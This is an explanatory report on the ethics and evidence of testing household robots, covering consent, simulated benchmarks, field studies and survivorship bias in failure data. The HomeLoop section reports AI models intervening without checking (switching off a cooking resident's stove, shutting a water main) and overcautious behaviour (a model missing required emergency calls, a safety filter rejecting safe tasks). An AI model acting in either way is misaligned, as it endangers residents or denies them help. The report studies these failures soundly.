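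The first two of these difficulties are smaller in a home than around a chemical plant, for example. Most of a home robot's risks are confined to the home, so the household can name nearly everyone affected. A veto also has little effect beyond the household, because a flatmate who refuses keeps the robot out of only one flat.

A maker cannot tell buyers how often its robot injures children if nobody knows, but it can tell them how many hours the robot has worked in homes, which chores it has never done near a child, and that they will be part of a test. Someone who buys the robot knowing this has agreed to an uncertain risk, and should be free to reconsider as the maker learns more.

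### One household, five kinds of consent

Suppose a mother buys a humanoid robot to do the dishes. She has read the maker's warnings and signed the contract. Her two-year-old lives with her, her father visits on Sundays, a cleaner comes on Tuesdays, and the neighbour's dog sometimes gets in through the garden door.

Mollen uses the term *research bystanders* for people, like the visitors, whom a test affects although they are not its intended subjects. His example is Elaine Herzberg. An experimental self-driving Uber car killed her in March 2018 as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to identify her as a collision risk, the human monitor was distracted by a phone, and neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the test. Uber could not have asked Herzberg for consent, because it had no way of knowing who would cross the road. The maker does not know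 who is coming to the mother's house, but she usually does, so it depends on her to inform visitors.

A buyer's consent covers the risk to herself, as long as she can withdraw it. Mollen compares a person who lets researchers install a device at home with one who moves into an experimental house. To withdraw, the first can have the device taken away, while the second has to find somewhere else to live. A robot can also be taken away, but withdrawing costs the buyer money if she has paid $20,000 for it and the maker will not take it back. A subscription makes withdrawal easier than such a purchase does.

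A two-year-old cannot consent, and a parent's permission is not the same as the child's consent. Parents often accept risks for their children, such as stairs and ovens, but they roughly know what those risks are, which is harder with a new robot. Van de Poel's condition on vulnerable people limits what the mother may accept on the child's behalf. Clean dishes are hardly a special benefit to a toddler, so under this condition the child needs extra protection or should stay out of the test. Running the robot only when the child is asleep or out of the house is more reliable than having it stop when it detects the child, because it might miss a toddler behind a chair.

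The grandfather can consent if someone tells him what the robot does and what nobody yet knows about it. But he can no longer visit his grandchild without taking part in a test of a new machine, a change that Mollen calls *coupling*. Coupling is more troubling the more the original activity matters, and seeing a grandchild matters a great deal. Here it is easy to undo, because his daughter can switch the robot off on Sundays. Since this is little trouble for her, she should offer before he has to ask.

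For the cleaner, the test comes with the job. If he fears losing the work, his agreement means little. He also gains nothing from the robot, which may eventually replace him. Mollen uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between two ways of weighing risks. If we add up everybody's risks and benefits, the hours the mother saves may outweigh a small risk to the cleaner. If each person's benefits must outweigh that person's own risks, the cleaner's exposure is unacceptable, unless perhaps she pays him extra for it. The individual standard is better here because the mother can easily keep the robot off while he works, without cutting his pay.

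A dog can't consent to a robot test. Its owner could give permission if she brought it along, but not if it wandered in by itself. The dog may run between the robot's legs or grab a towel from its hand, and the 30 kg machine could fall on it. Only physical precautions can protect the dog, such as a closed door and a robot that is stable and limited in the force it can apply. These would also protect a child from next door who came in unexpectedly.

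### Who should check the maker's plans?

An ethics committee would normally review a university's plan to study ten AI robots in family homes and ask how the study might affect people such as a toddler or a cleaner, but a company that sells ten thousand robots may face no comparable review. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) finds no good reason for this difference. Company tests and academic studies can both cause harm, take place in the same surroundings and serve commercial or public goals. Scientists might have special professional duties, but Mollen doubts that these justify the difference, though he admits that his argument on this point is inconclusive.

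The gap also allows what Mollen calls *regulatory arbitrage*, in which researchers place the sensitive part of a study outside the rules. In one case, Facebook altered how many positive and negative posts some users saw, to find out whether this changed the mood of their own posts. Cornell University's review board decided it did not need to review the study because the university's researchers were using data Facebook had already collected. He does not accuse the researchers of deliberately evading review, but a robot maker and a university could divide a study of household failures in the same way.

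The European Union's AI Act closes part of the gap. In the version Mollen discusses, companies that test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions must obtain informed consent, add safeguards for certain vulnerable groups and make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. But some physical effects of a robot's decisions, such as a broken glass, cannot be reversed. The conditions also cover testing before a system enters the market, so they offer little to families when a company learns from how its robot performs in their homes after they have bought it as a finished product.

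Mollen concedes that there is little evidence on whether ethics rules reduce harm. But a good reason for outside review is that a reviewer who works for neither the maker nor the buyer would consider the interests of other people in the home, such as toddlers and cleaners.

### The comparison with drug trials

Drug makers already face outside control of this kind. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a company that promises to address a drug's known safety problems through "gradual iterative deployment" and urges people to start taking it now to get a feel for the future. Nobody would take this seriously, because a drug maker must first test its product on informed volunteers, in several phases, and show that it is safe and effective. Mizrahi was criticising OpenAI, but his objection applies at least as strongly to a machine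 that can break someone's arm.

In one respect, the comparison with medical trials makes testing robots in homes look more acceptable than it is. As van de Poel notes, medical risks usually fall on individuals, and in a drug trial those individuals have agreed to take the drug. The dishwashing robot also endangers people who have not agreed to the test.

Robot makers can reply that they can restrict, update or stop a robot, whereas nobody can take back a pill once a patient has swallowed it. This argument holds for faults that first appear in mild form, provided the maker hears about them. If several robots start dropping cups, for example, the maker can bar the whole fleet from handling glass that same day. But these controls can't prevent an injury that comes without warning.

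It is also weaker for learned behaviour than for mechanical parts. Mollen points out that engineers can redesign a toaster or a car after a specific fault, but cannot so easily change a large language model after a single bad outcome. The model that controls a home robot's movements is similarly hard to correct, because retraining it to fix one fault may change other behaviour.

Ordinary appliances such as dishwashers have also improved through use, and nobody demands clinical trials for them. This is a fair reply in defence of a new robot vacuum cleaner, because makers have long experience with similar machines. They have no comparable experience with a humanoid that carries knives past a toddler, so using the same defence for it means assuming the safety that the maker still has to demonstrate.

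The most persuasive reply is that some failures cannot be found in advance. Mollen argues that tests may cover only known capabilities, and that it is hard to model everything a system will meet in use. Drug testing allows for this too. Mizrahi acknowledges in The Hill that researchers continue to study a drug in a larger population after its approval. But this research follows the earlier phases of testing rather than replacing them.

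This reply justifies a closely monitored trial in the homes of informed volunteers once the robot has passed every test its maker could reasonably run, but not selling it to the public while some of those tests remain undone. How much a maker may leave to be discovered in people's homes depends on how much it can first learn in laboratories and simulated homes.

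## Laboratory tests and simulated homes

A simulator is a program that calculates how objects move and collide. In it, a robot can drop a thousand glasses without endangering a child. The program records every drop, including those nobody would notice in a real home, so the reporting probability is 100%. Laboratory tests with real robots are slower, but engineers can measure exactly what happens. Four studies from 2026 show how much a maker could learn from such tests before any household is at risk, although none tested an AI model that runs a household robot now on sale.

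### Planning for a dropped glass

Most safety research tries to make failures less likely. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, instead assume that the robot will fail at some point and ask what it would harm. They distinguish three sources of danger: the robot's body, the object it carries and whatever that object contains. For each step of a planned path, they estimate the chance that a failure at that moment would harm each person or thing nearby, and multiply it by a severity score. The planner then looks for the path with the lowest total cost:

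total cost = Σ<sub>t</sub> [ *V*<sub>t</sub> + *w* × Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *P*<sub>t</sub>(*i*, *j* | failure) × *S*(*i*, *j*) ]

Here *V*<sub>t</sub> is the cost of the movement at step *t*. *P*<sub>t</sub> is the chance that part *j* of the robot harms person or thing *i* if a failure happens at that step, *S* is the severity of that harm, and *w* sets how much safety counts relative to efficiency.

Suppose *w* is 1 and the direct route to the cupboard has a movement cost of 2. At one step the glass passes above a child's hand, where a drop would have a 30% chance of cutting her, with a severity of 10. The total cost is 2 + 1 × 0.3 × 10 = 5. A detour that endangers nobody has a total cost of 3, all of it from movement, so the planner chooses the detour. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how often the robot drops glasses, which is useful for a new robot whose failure rate is unknown.

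Nguyen's team needed many failures to test the idea, so they built FailBench, a simulator that can introduce faults such as a worn joint, a drifting sensor or a weak grip.

The published test covers only dropped objects. A simulated arm carried an object across a table along four paths, 60 times each. Each run had a 25% chance of a drop at a random moment. The researchers gave some objects on the table a severity of 10 and others a severity of 2. They predicted harm from how much the carried object overlapped the objects below it, seen from above.

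| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Predicted total cost | Average harm in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The method correctly identified the safest path and the most harmful one, but the simulated harm was about ten times the prediction on path 1 and thirteen times on path 2. Path 2 also has the lowest predicted total cost, so a planner using these predictions would choose the path that did the most damage. If the simulated harm replaced the predicted harm, path 3 would have the lowest total cost. A likely reason is that the prediction considers only what lies directly below, while a falling object can also fly onward, bounce or roll. Chance may also have contributed, since each path had only about 15 drops.

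The planner also needs a complete list of what is in the room and how easily each thing could be harmed. The researchers entered the severity scores themselves. In a home, the robot would have to work out for itself, for example, that a blanket on the floor has a baby under it.

### Dangers that depend on context

A robot that knows what is in the room may still be unsafe. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), computer scientists at Berkeley argue that a robot should keep people and property safe even in situations unlike those in its training, and even when it cannot finish the chore. The position paper reports no new experiments, but it describes three ways a robot's protections can fail.

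A robot may miss a relation between objects. Suppose someone asks it to move a desk lamp whose cord loops around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot recognises the lamp and the pitcher, and plans a path that keeps its arm clear of the pitcher. As it moves the lamp, the cord drags the pitcher to the floor. The movement would have passed a collision check. Tsai and colleagues propose testing for this failure with pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the cord runs around the handle. A safe robot should behave differently in the two scenes, and if it cannot see the cord, it should look from another side or ask.

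A robot may also rely on outdated information about earlier chores. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and a new request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the robot's task record may even list it as clean, but it still has paint inside. A test that starts every chore in a freshly reset room cannot reveal this kind of failure, so some tests need to leave the effects of earlier chores in place.

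Finally, a robot may notice a danger too late to stop safely. This is the only one of the three problems for which the paper cites measurements of a physical failure. A robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the control program accounted for the water's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

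### Stopping an arm that carries water

Those figures come from the first version of *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026). The revised version reports more stops and different figures.

Hynninen and Kyrki treat water in a container carried by a robot arm as a pendulum that swings when the container speeds up or slows down. Twenty times a second, their program plans the next two seconds of movement and looks for the fastest stop that keeps the water's surface from tilting more than 5 degrees relative to the container. They compared it with a program that smooths the braking in the same way but ignores the water. In the tests, a real arm on a fixed base carried a cylinder 80 mm wide, with water at three depths, and they stopped the arm at two points in the same movement.

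| Where the arm stopped | Program | Time to stop | Greatest tilt of the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | Ignores the water | 0.66–0.72 s | 21.3–26.4° |
| Point 1 | Accounts for the water | 0.98–1.02 s | 5.0–5.9° |
| Point 2 | Ignores the water | 0.69–0.70 s | 8.3–9.6° |
| Point 2 | Accounts for the water | 0.68–0.70 s | 5.0–6.2° |

In a cylinder of this width, a tilt of 25 degrees raises the water at the edge by about 19 mm, and a tilt of 5 degrees by 3.5 mm. If the water stood a centimetre below the rim, only the larger tilt would spill it. An emergency stop that is safe with an empty cup could therefore spill hot tea on the person it is meant to protect.

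At point 1, the gentler stop took about 0.3 seconds longer. The arm was moving at roughly half a metre per second, so if it slowed evenly, it would travel about 7 cm further. That could matter if a child's head were 5 cm away. At point 2, the gentler stop took no longer. The robot therefore cannot use a single safe stopping distance, because the distance depends on its load and how it is moving when somebody steps in front of it.

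The experiment also compared simulation with reality. For the deepest water at point 1, the simulator predicted a stop in 0.87 seconds with a tilt of 4.8 degrees, while the real arm took 0.98 seconds and reached 5.3 degrees. Both errors are small, but they make the stop look safer than it was, and a cylinder of water is much easier to simulate than a kitchen. The results do not cover a humanoid that might also fall over, or a mug with a more complicated shape. The program must also know roughly how the water will swing. When the researchers deliberately set the length of its pendulum 50% too high, the tilt rose to 7.7 degrees.

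### Responding to alarms in a simulated house

A robot that stops perfectly can still choose the wrong action. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such decisions in a simulated house with a robot, residents, cameras and connected devices such as smoke alarms. When the smoke alarm sounds, the cause may be oil overheating or burning in a pan, ordinary cooking or a broken sensor, and the right response depends on which it is. Six AI models that interpret images and text each attempted 20 tasks twice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 12 of the 20 tasks in each round.

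Of the 240 attempts, 122 failed. In 42 of the failures the model did something the task forbade, such as shutting off the water main because of a spilled watering can. In 16 it left out something the task required, such as calling the emergency services about a fire. Many of the wrongful interventions happened because the model acted before it looked. Astra switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm, and recognised only about 15 seconds later that a resident was cooking dinner. It had time to check, because even in the task with an overheating pan, the pan would not catch fire until 170 seconds after the alarm.

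Telling a model to be more careful about intervening might not help. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, made no forbidden interventions in these attempts, but across all its tests in the house it made only one of 20 required emergency calls. ElMallah and colleagues report a similar drawback with a safety filter in SafeAgentBench, an earlier test with 450 hazardous instructions and 300 safe ones. The filter blocked unsafe steps but also rejected many safe tasks.

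HomeLoop counts an interrupted dinner and an unreported fire as one failure each. If failures are judged by their worst plausible outcome, the 16 missed interventions may well matter more than the 42 wrongful ones.

The researchers then tried Gemma in ten other simulated homes, on 174 combinations of home and task. It succeeded in 42.0% of them, compared with the 60.3% expected from its results on the same tasks in the original house. All 174 combinations were possible, since a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation had completed them. Gemma also made forbidden interventions in 15 attempts, and it switched off a resident's stove in seven of the eight homes where it faced the cooking task. A maker that tested only in its own model kitchen would have missed most of these problems.

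This comparison covers one model and one attempt per combination, so the size of the drop could be quite different for another robot. HomeLoop also simplifies the physical work. The robot's movements are idealised, object recognition uses the simulator's own data, and the simulated house pauses while the model generates its response. HomeLoop therefore tests judgement and gives almost no information about how often a robot would make physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

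### What an exam for robots leaves out

Physical mistakes are easier to study in the *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots. It tests coding agents, which are AI systems that can steer a robot directly, write a program to control it, or train a separate model to do so. In the standard setting, an agent receives only the robot's sensor data and usually cannot restart. In the "privileged" setting, it has access to the exact state of the simulation and can restart without limit.

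GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 hard tasks in the privileged setting but only 30% of them in the standard setting. In separate runs, adding unlimited restarts to the standard setting raised its success rate from 28% to 53%, a larger gain than from giving it every object's exact position. A robot in a home can't restart to undo a mistake such as breaking a glass, so success rates from simulators that allow restarts are a poor guide to how well it would do housework.

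Wang and colleagues also divided 427 tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge, putting a tomato inside and closing it again. AI models labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong and what visibly happened there. Among 4,772 failures, 19% involved an inaccurate position, 17% a failure to make the necessary contact, 16% a loss of balance or a faulty gait, and 10% an object that slipped or fell from the robot's grip. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same standard test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with the 31% expected by chance. Engineers can therefore concentrate on the stages where most agents fail.

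However, the labels have serious gaps for safety. They do not count mistakes that an agent later corrects. If a robot drops a glass on the rug, picks it up and puts it in the cupboard, it passes, and the near miss never appears in the failure analysis, even though the simulator could have recorded it. The labels also do not record how severe a failure was, so a dropped towel and a dropped knife fall into the same category.

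The researchers assigned no failures to a safety stage because they treated safety rules as conditions on other stages. They labeled 3% of failures as broken rules, but used that label only when no more specific one fit, so the true share is probably higher. The labels also cannot separate perception errors from control errors. To stop a robot from knocking over glasses, an engineer needs to know whether it misjudged where the glass was or moved its hand badly.

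Other benchmarks fill some of these gaps. According to Tsai and colleagues, SafeManip checks whether robots follow rules about the order of actions, such as cleaning a contaminated tool before it touches a clean surface, and OopsieVerse measures damage from impact, heat and liquids. In IS-Bench, which ElMallah and colleagues also describe, the older model GPT-4o completed 81.3% of household tasks but only 33.8% safely, so more than half of its apparent successes were unsafe.

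### Which failures need a real home

Tests can catch a failure cheaply when engineers can describe the situation in advance and measure what goes wrong. Examples include spilling during an emergency stop, carrying a glass over a child and switching off a stove without looking. A maker can also run the same thousand simulated scenes before and after every software update, to check, for example, whether an update that gives the robot a firmer grip on wet glasses has made it worse at handling knives. These comparisons are more reliable than the failure rates themselves because many of the simulator's errors affect both versions.

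The cord around the pitcher is harder to test for, because somebody has to think of including it. The robot's sensors cannot detect some dangers. Tsai and colleagues point out that a hot glass can look almost the same as a cold one, and a simulator that tracks temperature is little help if the robot has only cameras. Other problems develop over months in one household, as finger joints wear out or a toddler discovers that the robot stops whenever she stands in front of it. Makers can add all of these to their tests, but usually only after seeing them happen.

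Even an excellent simulator could not supply the failure rate in use. That rate depends on two things:

λ = Σ<sub>s</sub> *h*<sub>s</sub> × *f*<sub>s</sub>

For each situation *s*, *h*<sub>s</sub> is how often it arises per robot-hour and *f*<sub>s</sub> is the chance that the robot fails when it does. Tests can estimate *f*<sub>s</sub> for the situations they include, but not how often those situations arise in people's homes. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody thought of.

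Suppose a robot drops one dry glass in 1,000 and one wet glass in 100. A laboratory that tests equal numbers of both will find 5.5 drops per 1,000 glasses. The same robot will drop 1.9 per 1,000 in a household where nine glasses in ten are dry, and 9.1 per 1,000 where nine in ten are wet.

More computing power would not show how often robots injure people in real homes. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed would complete three million hours in 125 days. If none of them injured anyone, the rule of three would put the injury rate below one per million hours, but only for the kitchens and mix of chores in the simulation. Simulated tests can also misstate how often robots fail. The hard tasks in the Embodied First Exam make failure look more common than it would be in ordinary housework, because they exclude tasks that an earlier test agent had already solved, while HomeLoop's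 idealised movements make failure look rarer.

A maker should therefore require a robot to pass these tests before release, but should not use the results to estimate risk. If a robot throws water at a padded dummy in the laboratory, the maker has good reason to keep it away from families. Even if the robot passes, the maker still needs observations of robots in occupied homes to learn how often dangerous situations occur and which ones the tests left out.

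## Field studies of robots living with households

In a field study, researchers place a robot in ordinary homes for weeks or months and observe what happens. They can see which situations arise in occupied homes and what people do when the robot fails, which they cannot learn in a laboratory. They have studied robot vacuum cleaners, social robots and assistive robots for older people this way. None of the robots described here used a vision-language-action model, so their failure rates are a poor guide to NEO's, but the way families treat robots has probably changed much less than the robots have.

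### How researchers follow a robot at home

Between June 2007 and August 2008, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta. *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) describes what happened over six months and 149 home visits. The researchers visited the homes a week before the robot arrived, on the day it arrived, and two weeks, two months and six months afterward. At each later visit, they asked the same questions and had people mark on a floor plan where the robot had cleaned.

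The researchers found it hard to learn what happened between their visits. *Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009), an earlier paper on the study's methods, says that the team first wanted participants to keep a record with a disposable camera or a scrapbook. After four households only one person had recorded anything, so the team asked people to send an e-mail if something unusual happened, including accidents. Seven participants did, in a study with 48 adults, and some of their messages had nothing to do with failures. One woman wrote that she had renamed her robot from Andreas to Ricky. A maker that waits for e-mails from customers should probably expect fewer, because its customers have not agreed to help with research.

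The researchers' visits changed what people said. Participants tended to praise the robot, perhaps because they associated it with the visitors. Some who had hardly used it felt guilty and talked about how often they should have run it. The researchers therefore gave participants a cartoon of two people talking and asked them to fill in the speech bubbles, which made it easier for them to complain. They also interviewed families together, so that a husband or a teenager could correct what another family member said.

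Ricky's owner later wrote that the robot had broken down. The researchers wanted to see how people coped with trouble, so they asked her to try to fix it herself first. She replied angrily that they must have given everyone a Roomba "preprogrammed to fail". The later paper mentions a household, apparently hers, that liked how well the robot cleaned but gave up on it after five months because it failed so often. If that household was hers, the study lost one of its most diligent reporters. A maker could lose diligent reporters in the same way by answering their reports with troubleshooting steps.

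Households in field studies also tend to be favourable to the robot from the start. The Atlanta households could keep theirs, which the manufacturer had donated. For a similar Swiss study, *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013), Fink, Bauwens and colleagues deliberately avoided recruiting people with no interest in having one. Paying customers are interested too, but they may be less patient with a machine that cost them $20,000.

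### Owners who adapt the home to the robot

Before the Roombas arrived, every household in the Atlanta study expected to use one throughout the home. In the first weeks, the robots broke a full-sized mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. Owners were fairly forgiving because they thought the robot was still learning its surroundings. But this Roomba could not build a map of the home, and the owners did most of the learning. They folded up rugs before each run, put a book under a lamp that the robot kept trying to climb, and in one case cut the tassels off a rug. One family had planned to clean all three floors but after six months ran the robot only in busy areas such as the kitchen and living room.

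Fink's team, which followed nine households around Lausanne for six months in 2011, also saw people rearrange their homes for the robot. In the first days, a man who lived alone often came home to find his robot stuck. He worked out the cause each time, and within a week he had made the flat safe for it. For the rest of the study, he lifted the coffee table onto the sofa and moved the chairs away before each run. A 71-year-old woman cleared away magazines that had stood in her living room for more than two years, because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them.

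These workarounds make a robot look more reliable by making difficult situations rarer, but the robot is just as likely to fail when one arises. Suppose a robot gets stuck in 30% of runs when there is a cable on the floor and in 2% when the floor is clear. If there is a cable in half of all runs, the robot gets stuck in 16% of them. Once the owner starts picking up the cable nine times out of ten, the figure falls to about 3%. If the maker released an update in the same month, its engineers could easily credit the update with the improvement, although the next buyer's robot would still get stuck in 16% of runs.

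A parent might likewise start drying the glasses before the humanoid puts them away. This makes the kitchen safer, but the parent may never think to tell anyone. It works only while whoever is at home knows the routine. If a babysitter leaves the glasses wet, the child is exposed to the original fault, which the maker has had no reason to correct.

Over time, people also find it harder to describe what they do with a robot. After two months, one woman in Atlanta told the researchers that she no longer kept track of how she used hers, just as she didn't with her refrigerator or microwave. How participants used their robots hardly changed between the second month and the sixth, but they reported more technical problems, so they still noticed when a robot broke down. Small rescues, such as lifting it off the same rug every morning, are much easier to forget by the time somebody asks.

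Often nobody was home to see a failure. Most of the Swiss participants disliked the noise and decided to run the robot while they were out, though some felt uneasy about this. An owner who comes home will find a robot stuck under a sofa, but won't know if it narrowly missed a sleeping cat.

The household studies also found situations that a test engineer might not think of. Parents in Atlanta put their own feet under the moving robot to check that it was safe for their children. Swiss children let it bump into them, and some had it race a baby who was learning to crawl. Two months after the Atlanta study ended, a family wrote that their baby's favourite activity was to crawl to the Roomba and sit on it. This is mostly harmless with a vacuum cleaner, but a 30 kg humanoid could fall on a child who grabbed its leg, so its maker should assume that small children will approach it on purpose. These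 observations don't give a rate per robot-hour, but a laboratory can use them to choose which scenes to add to its tests.

### Hobbit in the homes of older people

Hobbit was a wheeled robot about 125 cm tall, with a touchscreen, a moving head and one arm. A European research project built it to help older people live at home for longer, mainly by preventing and detecting falls. Engineers programmed its behaviour as a set of tasks and rules for switching between them. In 2015 the project placed five of the robots in the homes of 18 people aged 75 or over in Austria, Greece and Sweden, for three weeks each. Vincze and Bajones stress in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes* that the users had no script. They could ask for whatever they liked at any time, without a researcher in the room.

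*Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) explains that the project excluded homes with stairs, high doorsteps or fixed carpets, and people whose pets moved about freely. Staff removed loose carpets and some mirrors, laid ramps over thresholds, and spent two to four days setting up the robot and teaching the user. Each user could then phone a personal contact at any time, and technicians came to the home if advice was not enough.

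Even with this support, many of the robot's functions often failed. The trials lasted about 370 days in total, including 31 days of introductions and 75 days with the robot switched off. Bajones reports the state of each function on the remaining 268 days, based on users' calls, the robot's logs and checks by staff.

| Function | Days not working | Days partly working | Days fully working |
|---|---|---|---|
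| Stop on command | 21 | 39 | 208 |
| Go to a chosen place | 24 | 61 | 183 |
| Handle an emergency | 31 | 82 | 155 |
| Follow the user | 197 | 31 | 40 |
| Give reminders | 103 | 147 | 18 |
| Pick up an object | 167 | 87 | 14 |

The most worrying figure is that the command to stop did not work, or worked only in part, on 60 of the 268 days. Hobbit could still be stopped by its off switch or by a bumper that cut its motors, but an 80-year-old across the room might not reach the switch in time. *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2016) recommends adding a cancel button that also works from a distance.

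The table counts days but not how often technicians had to visit, so its figures describe a robot with experts on call. Without those experts, a fault they repaired the next morning could have lasted the rest of the three weeks.

The published accounts differ widely on how well the arm worked. Vincze and Bajones write that it worked about half the time. In their 2016 chapter, Vincze and colleagues report that picking up objects worked without any difficulty on 18% of days. In Bajones's table, the function worked fully on 14 of 268 days, or 5%, but he gives percentages of about 20% because he counts a partly working day as half a working one. A maker could make an arm appear several times better just by changing the definition of success, so it should decide what counts as a success before it compares two versions.

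### Why the robot's own logs did not settle the matter

Hobbit's records of commands and its own internal state were easy to misread, although they ought to be more reliable than a user's memory. In these records, gestures appeared to be the main way people controlled the robot, but in interviews nearly everyone said they mainly used the touchscreen and call buttons. When someone reached for the screen, the robot often registered the arm movement as a signal to come closer.

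The logs also list 592 commands to pick up an object, of which 543 were cancelled. A command counted as cancelled if the user started another before it finished, or if the robot interrupted it to do something else. For the other 49, the logs show that the procedure ran to the end, but not whether the robot had anything in its hand. One Austrian household issued 272 of the commands, so engineers who trained a new model on these records would be fitting it largely to that home.

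Hobbit also raised far too many alarms. It triggered 555 emergency calls on its own, about two for every day of use, and users triggered another 94. Many false alarms came from the fall detector. Others came from the fitness programme, when the robot mistook exercises for a gesture asking for help. No real emergency occurred during the trials, so they could not show whether Hobbit would have recognised one. They do show that a robot that reports its own failures can create a new problem, because somebody has to find a real fall among hundreds of false alarms.

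Users did not always understand Hobbit's failures. When the robot did not react as expected, some wondered whether they had done something wrong, and people who blame themselves for a fault have little reason to report it.

Some of Hobbit's problems were caused by the homes. Depth cameras cannot detect glass. Some shelves stuck out just above the bumper, so the robot could hit them without triggering it. Some doorways were only 60 to 70 cm wide, and Hobbit was 56 cm wide at the shoulder. Robots using today's models would probably understand speech and recognise objects much better than Hobbit did, but they will still have to get around such shelves and through such doorways.

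The trial showed that the robot's arm was unreliable, but it was far too small to detect rare injuries or show that the robot was safe. Vincze and colleagues report that users tired of the robot after about two hours. At two hours a day, 268 days would give 536 robot-hours. Even with complete reporting and no injuries, the rule of three would only put the injury rate below about 5,600 per million hours.

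Outside help affects people's opinion of a robot as well as its performance. *User Feedback and Remote Supervision for Assisted Living with Mobile Robots* (Luperto, 2022) reports on autonomous robots in ten older people's apartments, over 130 weeks in total. The robots had difficulty working reliably in private apartments, and remote supervision made people more willing to accept them. Early results may therefore not hold if a maker starts with close supervision and later withdraws it. This matters for 1X, which plans fewer sessions with remote operators as NEO improves.

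### Households that give up

Some people stop using a robot long before it wears out. One man in Atlanta quit after a few runs because he had to clear the floor before each one. After six months, two of the nine Swiss households had stopped using the robot, four used it now and then, and only three had made it part of their routine. The number that stopped may be three, because Fink and colleagues count the 71-year-old woman among the occasional users but also write that she stopped altogether after about three months.

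The two Swiss households that stopped using the robot had begun with the highest expectations, and the three that kept using it had begun with the lowest. With so few homes, this could be chance. Makers still have reason to advertise carefully, since a disappointed household that stops using the robot also stops supplying evidence.

Only one Hobbit user ended the trial early. The robot had twice driven out of its docking station for no apparent reason, and after the second time the user no longer felt safe. Vincze and Bajones note that users accepted navigation that succeeded 98% of the time. Users tolerated a robot that sometimes failed to arrive, as long as they understood what it was doing. An engineer reading a log might not have counted the two trips out of the docking station as failures.

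The largest of these studies put 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk asked people why they refused or abandoned the robot, a question researchers had seldom studied. Another paper of theirs, *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), reports on questionnaires and interviews at six points in time. People's opinion of the robot fell at first and rose again after longer use. The researchers see this as the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things better as they become familiar.

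Such a rise may also occur because the people who disliked the robot have left. In the Swiss ratings, for example, the overall impression on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 6.2 among those who adopted the robot, 4.5 among occasional users and 3.8 among those who gave up. If each household counts equally, the average is 4.9. Without the two households that gave up, it would be 5.2, although nobody had changed their mind. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by comparing the early ratings of people who stayed with those of people who left.

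### How abandonment distorts a maker's records

The same thing happens to failure rates. Suppose a maker places robots in 100 homes. In 50 of them, which have wide doors and clear floors, the robot fails at 2% of chores. In the other 50, which are cramped and cluttered, it fails at 20%. If every home uses the robot equally often, the overall failure rate is 11%. Suppose 40 of the cramped households then lose patience and switch the robot off. The rate among the remaining 60 homes is (50 × 2% + 10 × 20%) / 60, or 5%. The maker's recorded failure rate has fallen by more than half, even though the robot has not improved in any home.

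When households where a robot works badly stop using it, the remaining data makes the robot look better than it is and can also skew its development. Engineers improve a robot with the data they have, and after the first months most of it comes from homes where the robot already works. The next version may then be even better suited to homes with wide doors and clear floors, while customers in cramped flats keep having the old problems and keep leaving.

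Injuries could distort the record further. A family whose child has been hurt will probably switch the robot off that day, and families who have had a bad scare may do the same. The homes with the most dangerous combination of robot, furniture and children would then be among the first to drop out of the data. Enthusiasts can bias the data the other way, because they use the robot more and so contribute more failures in total. A maker needs to know how much each household uses its robot before it can interpret any of these numbers.

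Medical researchers' standard protection against this problem is *intention-to-treat analysis*, which counts every patient who entered a trial in the group they started in, including those who stopped taking the drug. A robot maker could similarly publish the share of all original households where the robot was still doing its chores after six months. In the Swiss study, that share was three in nine. In the example above, the share would fall from 100% to 60% while the failure rate appeared to improve.

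This measure shows that something is wrong, but not what the problem is. Fink's team kept visiting and interviewing households after they had stopped using the robot, and a maker could interview such households by telephone. 1X plans to offer NEO by monthly subscription, so it will know the day a customer cancels. Two weeks without use is an earlier sign, and the owner may still remember then which rug, doorway or broken glass finally made them stop using the robot.

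## Customer reviews, press tests and court claims

Reviews, newspaper tests and lawsuits don't need the maker's approval, so they can reveal failures that a company would rather not disclose. A household that has given up on its robot may still write about it online. But these accounts come only from people who had a reason to go public, and they seldom show how many others had the same experience.

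### Ten thousand reviews of household robots

*Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures* (Honig, Bartal and colleagues, 2022) classifies 10,072 Amazon reviews of small household robots by the failures customers described. More than four-fifths of the reviews were about vacuum cleaners. The paper distinguishes twelve types of failure in three categories. Technical failures come from hardware or software, such as a battery that no longer holds its charge. Interaction failures arise between the robot and the people or things around it, such as when an owner can't work out how to set a schedule. Service failures are failures by the company, such as a repair department that never answers.

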